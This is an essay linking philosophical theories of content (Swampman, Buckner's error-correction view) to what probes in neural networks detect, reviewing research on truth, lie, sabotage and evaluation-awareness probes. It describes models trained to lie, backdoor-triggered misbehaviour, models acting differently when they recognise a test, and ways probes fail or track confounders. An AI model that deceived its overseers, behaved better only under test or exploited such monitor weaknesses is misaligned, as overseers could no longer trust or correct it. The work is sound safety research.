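The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman, whom *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes as a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of a person, created by a fluke. Swampman behaves just like the original, but neither evolution nor learning produced him. Since he has no history, his states seem to have no functions and therefore no content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which defends the theory, reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave Swampman as their main reason for rejecting it.

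A network counterpart would be a random list of numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights exactly. Ordinary copies differ, since people copy a trained network because its training worked. The random network would label the same cows as horses, but under this theory it would not be a mistake for its direction to fire.

Landau and Keren describe Shea's reply that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The random network could do the same if somebody trained it further. With frozen weights, it couldn't learn, but Shea also counts contributions to a system's persistence as a source of function. People might keep the network in service because its horse detections were useful, and this could eventually give the direction a function.

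Whether or not we find this convincing, the Swampman case shows a limit on what a researcher can learn from a network's history. The two networks have the same weights, so they will respond identically to every picture, intervention and further training step. If we know a network's full present state and its future inputs, knowing its past can't improve our predictions. Its history may still supply a standard for what counts as an error, and it is useful evidence about networks we only partly understand. But outside researchers often can't use this evidence, because many developers don't publish their training data.

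### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner proposes to determine a representation's content from its future revisions instead of its history. In his theory, the content is whatever in the environment the representation is systematically likely to indicate better as a result of error correction, if it is revised at all.

Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so nothing in her history would mark the tiger as an exception. Yet it seems wrong to say her concept meant "cat or tiger". Buckner says it meant "cat" because children in her situation reliably learn to exclude tigers. By contrast, a frog that keeps snapping at pellets, however often it gets nothing to eat, does not represent flies in this sense.

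This might look circular, since an error is a failure to match the content and the content depends on how the system corrects errors. Buckner replies that the system can detect errors without knowing the final content. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, the prediction fails, and the person may give quacking more weight in future. Individual corrections can be wrong, but bad ones lead to more prediction errors and so tend not to last.

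He models this with a predictive autoencoder, a network that learns to predict its next inputs from its present ones. Training it to reduce its prediction errors makes it separate inputs that lead to different outcomes, while its small middle layer forces it to treat inputs with the same outcome alike. As a result, groups of features tend to settle near stable patterns in the environment, such as natural kinds of animal.

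The theory suggests an experiment on the horse direction. One could train a copy of a network that predicts the next frame of a video on scenes in which a torch lights up an animal in the dark, and then measure how often the direction fires on new dark frames that show horses or cows. Suppose the rates before this training were 0.95 for horses and 0.90 for cows.

| Firing on horses afterwards | Firing on night cows afterwards | What the theory suggests |
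|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | The direction was heading for "horse" |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | It was heading for "cow at night" |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | No sign that it was heading for "horse" |

In the last case, another direction might have learned to detect cows, and the original one might remain useful for both animals. A second copy of the network should receive the same amount of training on unrelated scenes, to show which changes come from the new evidence. The researcher also has to decide which direction in the retrained network succeeds the old one. Buckner chooses the closest match after each revision.

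He rules out supervised training as a source of content, because a programmer who supplies the label "cow" has already supplied the content that the theory should explain. The experiment therefore uses video, where the later frames come from the scene and nobody has to label them.

However, a direction that really meant "horse or cow at night" might also stop responding to cows if further training rewarded that change. The result shows what the direction becomes under new evidence, and we need Buckner's theory to conclude that this was its content all along. Different evidence could also produce different results in copies of the same network. Buckner accepts that content depends on the environment, and that a child's concept could have been developing into a concept of tigers or could split in two. A researcher therefore has to specify the environment before the test, because otherwise they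 could get almost any label by choosing the training data.

Applying the theory to deployed networks raises two further problems. Buckner assigns contents to representations at the level of a whole agent, and a single direction may not count as such a representation. Also, a network with frozen weights no longer corrects its errors, so it resembles the frog.

### Learning a new cue

Buckner's theory also offers a test of whether a feature stands for a thing or for its appearance. Dretske suggested in 1986 that a creature represents a distant object, rather than some nearer sign of it, if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the object. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which leaves a finite list of signs that the creature's internal state could stand for instead. The same objection applies to a network whose weights are frozen, because it has also stopped learning.

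Buckner and two biologists tried something similar with ravens, which hide food and protect it when rivals are watching. Sceptics had argued that ravens respond only to another bird's line of gaze and have no concept of seeing. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person had hidden. Later they hid food in a room with an open peephole while a loudspeaker played sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a rival could see them through an open window, although there was no rival present and so no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that the ravens had represented seeing all along, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

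For the horse direction, the new cue could be the sound of hoofbeats. Suppose a network predicts video and sound but has never received sound with pictures of horses. The label "looks like a horse" becomes less plausible if further training makes the direction respond to hoofbeats in complete darkness, and more plausible if the direction still responds only to the outline while other directions come to respond to the sound. But as in the torch experiment, training may have changed the direction's content instead of revealing it.

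### What a torch would show

One commenter's flashlight test counts a firing as mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, which is more direct and doesn't involve selection. The commenter also wanted to allow for mistakes about things that have never mattered to anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

The test needs no further training. A researcher can give a video-predicting network a dark frame, record its prediction for the next frame, after the torch comes on, and compare it with the actual frame. To find out whether the horse direction is responsible for the prediction, they can remove the activation along it and see whether the prediction changes.

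A single failed prediction doesn't always show that the network could have done better. If 1,000 horses and 20 cows look identical in the dark, the best forecast gives a horse a probability of 0.98, and its surprisal is 5.7 bits when the animal is a cow. A network that always predicts equal chances has a surprisal of only 1 bit on each cow, but also 1 bit on each horse, so its average is 1 bit, compared with 0.14 for the best forecast. Training on prediction errors will therefore favour the best forecast, despite its higher surprisal on cows.

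The commenter's test would count the direction's 20 firings on cows as mistakes, and most people would probably agree that someone who expected a horse and found a cow had made a mistake. But if the direction's reading expresses a probability of 0.98, its forecasts are correct on average. We can check this by grouping the dark frames by reading and counting how many in each group show horses. If the reading gives a 98% probability of a horse in a group where only 60% of the frames show horses, chance alone doesn't explain the error.

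The test also works only for features that affect predictions we can check, and its result depends on which predictions we choose. The direction might lead the network to predict four legs and a tail, which would be right for either animal, and a mane, which would be wrong for the cow. If we check only the prediction about legs, we will find no error.

Another suggestion from the comments is to train small networks on tasks that reward an imperfect detector, for example because the signal is noisy and misses are penalized more than false alarms. Researchers would know the complete training history, could give copies of the networks new evidence, and could check every prediction. They could then see whether tests based on gradients, further training and failed predictions classify the same firings as mistakes. The tests could well disagree. If a miss is penalized a hundred times as heavily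 as a false alarm, training may reward a warning feature for firing on doubtful cases, even though most of those firings turn out to be false alarms.

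## When does the difference matter for detectors of truth and deception?

An engineer might object that these tests are unnecessary in practice. We can use the horse direction's firing rates to predict when it will fire, whether or not we call its firings on cows at night mistakes. The objection is strongest for monitors, because their users mainly want alarms to go off in the right cases.

### Where prediction is enough

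*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in language-model agents that use tools, contains a case where the objection is clearly right. One of its probes tests for falsification in the records of agents that run on Google's Gemini. The researchers replayed each record through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and gave the probe that model's activations. The probe reached an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.979, so it ranked a record with falsification above one without it about 98% of the time. It can't have detected a deceptive state inside Gemini, since it had no access to Gemini's activations, but this doesn't matter to someone who has to sort thousands of records.

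That person cares mainly about the number of false alarms. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Suppose that person screens 100,000 records, and one in 1,000 contains a falsification. If we treat the false-alarm rates as rates per record, the looser threshold catches about 57 of the 100 falsifications and raises about 2,000 false alarms, while the stricter one catches about 19 and raises about 1,000. There would probably be more false alarms in practice, because a record has several turns and each can raise an alarm.

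*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for sabotage by agents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate monitoring model did. It also outperformed the agent's self-monitoring and the agent's own report. Performance was still improving when the training set reached its full size of 152,980 examples.

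We can measure rates like these on familiar inputs without deciding what a probe's direction represents. On unfamiliar inputs, we have to rely on the label. Suppose a truth probe fires on true statements and on a few falsehoods that many textbooks repeat. The labels "true" and "asserted in textbooks" may fit the test set equally well, but they lead us to expect different readings for a true statement too obscure for any textbook. The label also matters if we want to know whether a model lied. Lying means asserting something one believes is false, so we need to know what the model takes to be true.

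### A probe that is too accurate

Suppose for now that a language model has beliefs, and that it is wrong about 100 of 1,000 statements. A probe that perfectly reveals the model's beliefs will be only 90% accurate, because it will be wrong on the same 100 statements. If another probe is 95% accurate, a researcher who chooses by accuracy will pick that one, even though it must misreport the model's beliefs on at least 50 statements.

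To see why, let m be the number of statements that the model gets wrong, q the number that the probe gets wrong, and k the number that both get wrong. Each statement is either true or false, so the probe and the model disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. The number of disagreements is

m + q − 2k.

Here m = 100, q = 50, and k can range from 0 to 50, so they disagree on 50 to 150 statements.

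| Probe's accuracy against the facts | Fewest departures from the model's beliefs | Most departures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 300 |
| 90% | 0 | 200 |
| 95% | 50 | 150 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a model has false beliefs about 100 of 1,000 statements. A probe that matches the facts on all 1,000 must disagree with the model's beliefs on those 100. Even a score of 90% doesn't show that a probe has found the beliefs, because its 100 errors could be on different statements from the model's.

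Suppose half of the 1,000 statements are true, and the model's only errors are believing 60 falsehoods and disbelieving 40 truths. If it now asserts all 1,000, it lies 480 times, because it disbelieves 440 of the falsehoods and 40 of the truths. The belief direction identifies all 480 lies. A researcher who scores it against the facts will count 40 of those as false alarms and the 60 falsehoods that the model sincerely asserted as misses. A probe that tracks the facts perfectly would wrongly flag those 60 sincere assertions as lies and miss the 40 lies in which the model asserted a truth it disbelieved.

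The disjunction problem also arises here. If the 60 falsehoods are popular myths, "true or a popular myth" fits the belief direction better than "true" does, and under that label the model isn't mistaken about the myths.

A probe could be more accurate than the model's own beliefs by using what it learned in its own training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe that had learned the rules might recover the moves from the activations and work out the colour of every square, even if the model never represents the board. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts rely entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions, and he doesn't use them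 when he buys shares.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained without truth labels was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. The models may have represented some truths that their answers didn't reflect, but the probe's higher accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a probe can also do better by combining information that the model never combines.

One remedy is to discard the statements that the model gets wrong. In the example, this leaves 900 statements, on which the belief direction scores 100%. If the other probe's 50 errors all fall among the discarded statements, that probe scores 100% too. The researcher no longer prefers the wrong probe, but has discarded the statements that could have shown it was wrong.

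*Telling FIBS* uses a better standard in one of its tests. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions to find out what they believed, pressured them to change their answers, and tested whether probes could tell if the new answer matched the original belief. For models from Qwen3.5-9B upwards, both the probe and the model's own report scored near the maximum. This standard doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a probe isn't penalised for revealing a false belief. However, it assumes that the first answer was sincere and that the pressure didn't change the model's mind. If the model was persuaded, its new answer was honest, and flagging it as deceptive would be a false alarm.

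### Truth probes and the word "not"

A truth probe can also fail in a much simpler way. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann used Meta's language model LLaMA 30b to rebuild an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. For each topic, Levinstein and Herrmann trained ten probes on the activations for the other topics, kept the best one and tested it on the topic left out. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

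They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Fourth from last | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Eighth from last | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

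For the last column, the training data included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still did little better than chance. A probe whose reading didn't depend on "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy would fall to roughly 0.18. The actual figures suggest that the readings depended somewhat on the word, but not enough.

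The method of Burns and colleagues, called contrast-consistent search, seemed better suited to negation because it trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements. If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities p₊ and p₋, its loss for the pair is

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for opposites. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. It also rewards overconfidence, because answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16 while answers of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, however confident the model itself is.

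When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA, the probes achieved a low loss but were only 50–57% accurate. In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The probes had learned to detect "not", which minimizes the loss because exactly one statement in each pair contains it.

More negated examples might well fix this particular failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper worry is that researchers can only train on statements whose truth value they are sure of. That excludes most of economics and philosophy. On the remaining statements, "true" coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". If some statements are mislabeled, one of these properties may even fit the labels better than "true" does.

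Yetman replies that this is no reason to give up on probes, because "not all correlations are spurious." If every probe fails, we have good though not conclusive evidence that the activations carry no information about truth or about anything correlated with it. If a probe succeeds, the activations do carry information about truth, even if they do so through some other property. He compares this to the early visual cortex, where activity directly indicates patterns on the retina but the brain uses it to find out about objects.

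He is right about the information. But in his comparison, we know that later parts of the brain use the retinal patterns to recognise objects. To make the same claim about a truth probe's direction, we would need to show that later layers use it as a sign of truth. A lie detector also has to work in unusual cases, where the correlations between truth and other features are most likely to fail.

### Four standards for belief

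Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives rephrasings the same answer, and also works for combinations such as "A and B".
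- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy to the philosophical principle of charity, which says we can't interpret someone unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true. Fodor complained that causal theories extend charity so far that error becomes impossible. Herrmann and Levinstein use it only as a starting point. They require accuracy on plain, settled questions, and they hope to detect systematically false beliefs once a method works on those. By this standard, the 90% direction passes, and the other probe's additional 5% doesn't count in its favor.

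A test for coherence would have exposed the probes that failed on negations, but it can't identify beliefs by itself, since "accepted by most people" may be nearly as coherent as "true". Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might therefore track truth in several ways, with no single direction for a probe to find.

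The standard most likely to separate the two probes in the example is use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend something to take out in the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation.

We could apply the same test to the statements on which the two probes disagree. Suppose a model wrongly treats the coast road as shorter than the mountain road and recommends it to a driver in a hurry. The statement "the coast road is shorter" gets a high reading on the belief direction and a low one on the more accurate probe. If lowering the reading on the belief direction makes the model recommend the mountain road, the model was using that direction even though the belief it encoded was false. Editing the other probe's direction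 might have no effect.

Interpreting such an experiment requires some knowledge of what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs also benefit a model that wants to deceive, but it will use them to produce very different answers. Harding requires that error be possible, which they consider redundant here because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

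### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Results from the large test sets now available for lie detectors suggest that many probes respond to something other than lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three language models and then tested probes from earlier work. The models answered questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false views, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

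The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that scores below 0.5 ranks false answers above true ones more often than not. In the first column, each answer follows the instruction that produced it, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. In the second column, both the true and the false answer follow the instruction to play the character. The third column comes from a separate test in which a model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

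| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same character | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Simple facts and their negations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

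Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data that include cases where the instructions require a wrong answer, so obeying them no longer always means telling the truth. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the bracket test, and that one gave reversed readings in several of the other tests. Training on negations fixed the problem that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but not this one.

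The bracket test is good evidence that the probes were wrong, because a formatting rule is unlikely to change what a model takes 7+6 to be. The tests with characters are harder to interpret. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can mislead users even when the model is playing a role. But if a model playing a flat-earther temporarily represents the earth as flat, a probe that detected this would be right about the model and still fail the test. The researchers also discarded questions that the assistant got wrong, so their test can't distinguish a probe for the assistant's beliefs from a probe for the facts.

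They also don't claim to have found every confounder. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the instruction to play a character, so another confounder must have affected it.

#### Two labels for one probe

A low score can also make it seem that a model is hiding the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit is always the required answer, so a researcher who trains a probe on these trials will get exactly the same probe whether they label the data "truth" or "required answer".

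With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the required answer add up to 1. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals on every test trial. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer, so its low truth score does not show that the model had stopped representing the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

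In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new trials with allies. On the same trials with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The researcher could not have learned which probe to trust by testing them only on honest behaviour.

Data on rival labels can separate "truth" from "required answer" because the two labels differ there. This problem is easier than that of the horse direction, where the mistaken-horse and disjunctive accounts can predict the same firings in every case. But the researcher has to think of the rival label first. Even then, Jayabahu stresses, the result shows only that a probe can recover the bit. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt and reveal nothing about what the model believes or uses.

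#### Which state should set off the alarm?

A probe can detect lies perfectly and still miss deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some language models reliably mislead people without stating anything false. A truth probe that doesn't flag a misleading but true statement is working correctly as a lie detector, even though it fails to detect the deception.

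It can also be unclear whether a model is in the state that the probe is supposed to detect. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models trained to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model might be strategically deceptive, or it might have something more like a conditioned reflex. They argue that, in the worst case, there may be no determinate answer for current language models. If so, we can't call an alarm on such a model correct or false.

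These difficulties may help explain why no detector works everywhere. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes flagged responses that weren't deceptive, and attributes 70.6% of the variance in probes' performance to the instructions used to train them. It recommends separate probes for separate kinds of deception. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found lie classification hard to improve. Asking a model whether its statements were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and their best technique, which asked a model with extra training in honesty, raised it to 0.88.

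### Probes for awareness of being tested

A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary requests. Their training data usually pair standard benchmark questions with real users' messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied whether a prompt was a test separately from its format, for Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote users' requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The tests in casual format were first lines from a collection of test dialogues. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that a probe flagged as a test.

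| Prompts | Usual training | Training with format balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| First lines of test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Almost all the false alarms were requests in benchmark format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure produced almost no false alarms. Devbunova concludes that the usual probe detects the format, and that balanced training lets a probe learn the real distinction.

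However, the labels depend on where a prompt came from, not on how the model interprets the situation. A user's request that has been turned into a multiple-choice question looks like a test, and the model may well treat it as one. If it does, the probe has correctly detected that the model mistook the prompt for a test, much as with a cow at night. The probe doesn't fire on the opening lines of dialogues, but this is equally ambiguous, since those lines contain little evidence that the model is being tested. The balanced probe may also have learned to recognise the four sources of text, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same four. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes can't isolate models' awareness of being tested, not that models lack it.

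A natural response is to match the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. The researchers argue that this makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that a prompt's wording can greatly change the probe direction even when everything else is identical. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, put the same task text inside each, and took the difference in means as the direction for each of the 36 pairs of wordings. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only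 0.37, an angle of about 68°.

The choice of wording also determined whether the probes' scores seemed to rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction, and both results lie within this range. In Noël's data, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Four models are very few for a correlation, but he also found both signs in two other families of models.

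The standard test set also has the weakness that a classifier that only counted words could separate its test prompts from its ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe can therefore score well there without detecting how the model represents its situation. To measure how well, Noël took the pairs of activations used to compute one of the published directions and gave each pair's difference a random sign before averaging. The resulting direction no longer points from ordinary use towards tests, but it still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

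Noël says his experiments don't show whether models represent being tested. About 27% of the variance in his directions was common to all the wordings, and that part could reflect a representation of being tested or something else the wordings share. He recommends reporting the score for every wording, and estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine wordings if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. More wordings would make the score more stable, but a stable score could still come from a probe that responds to the prompt's format.
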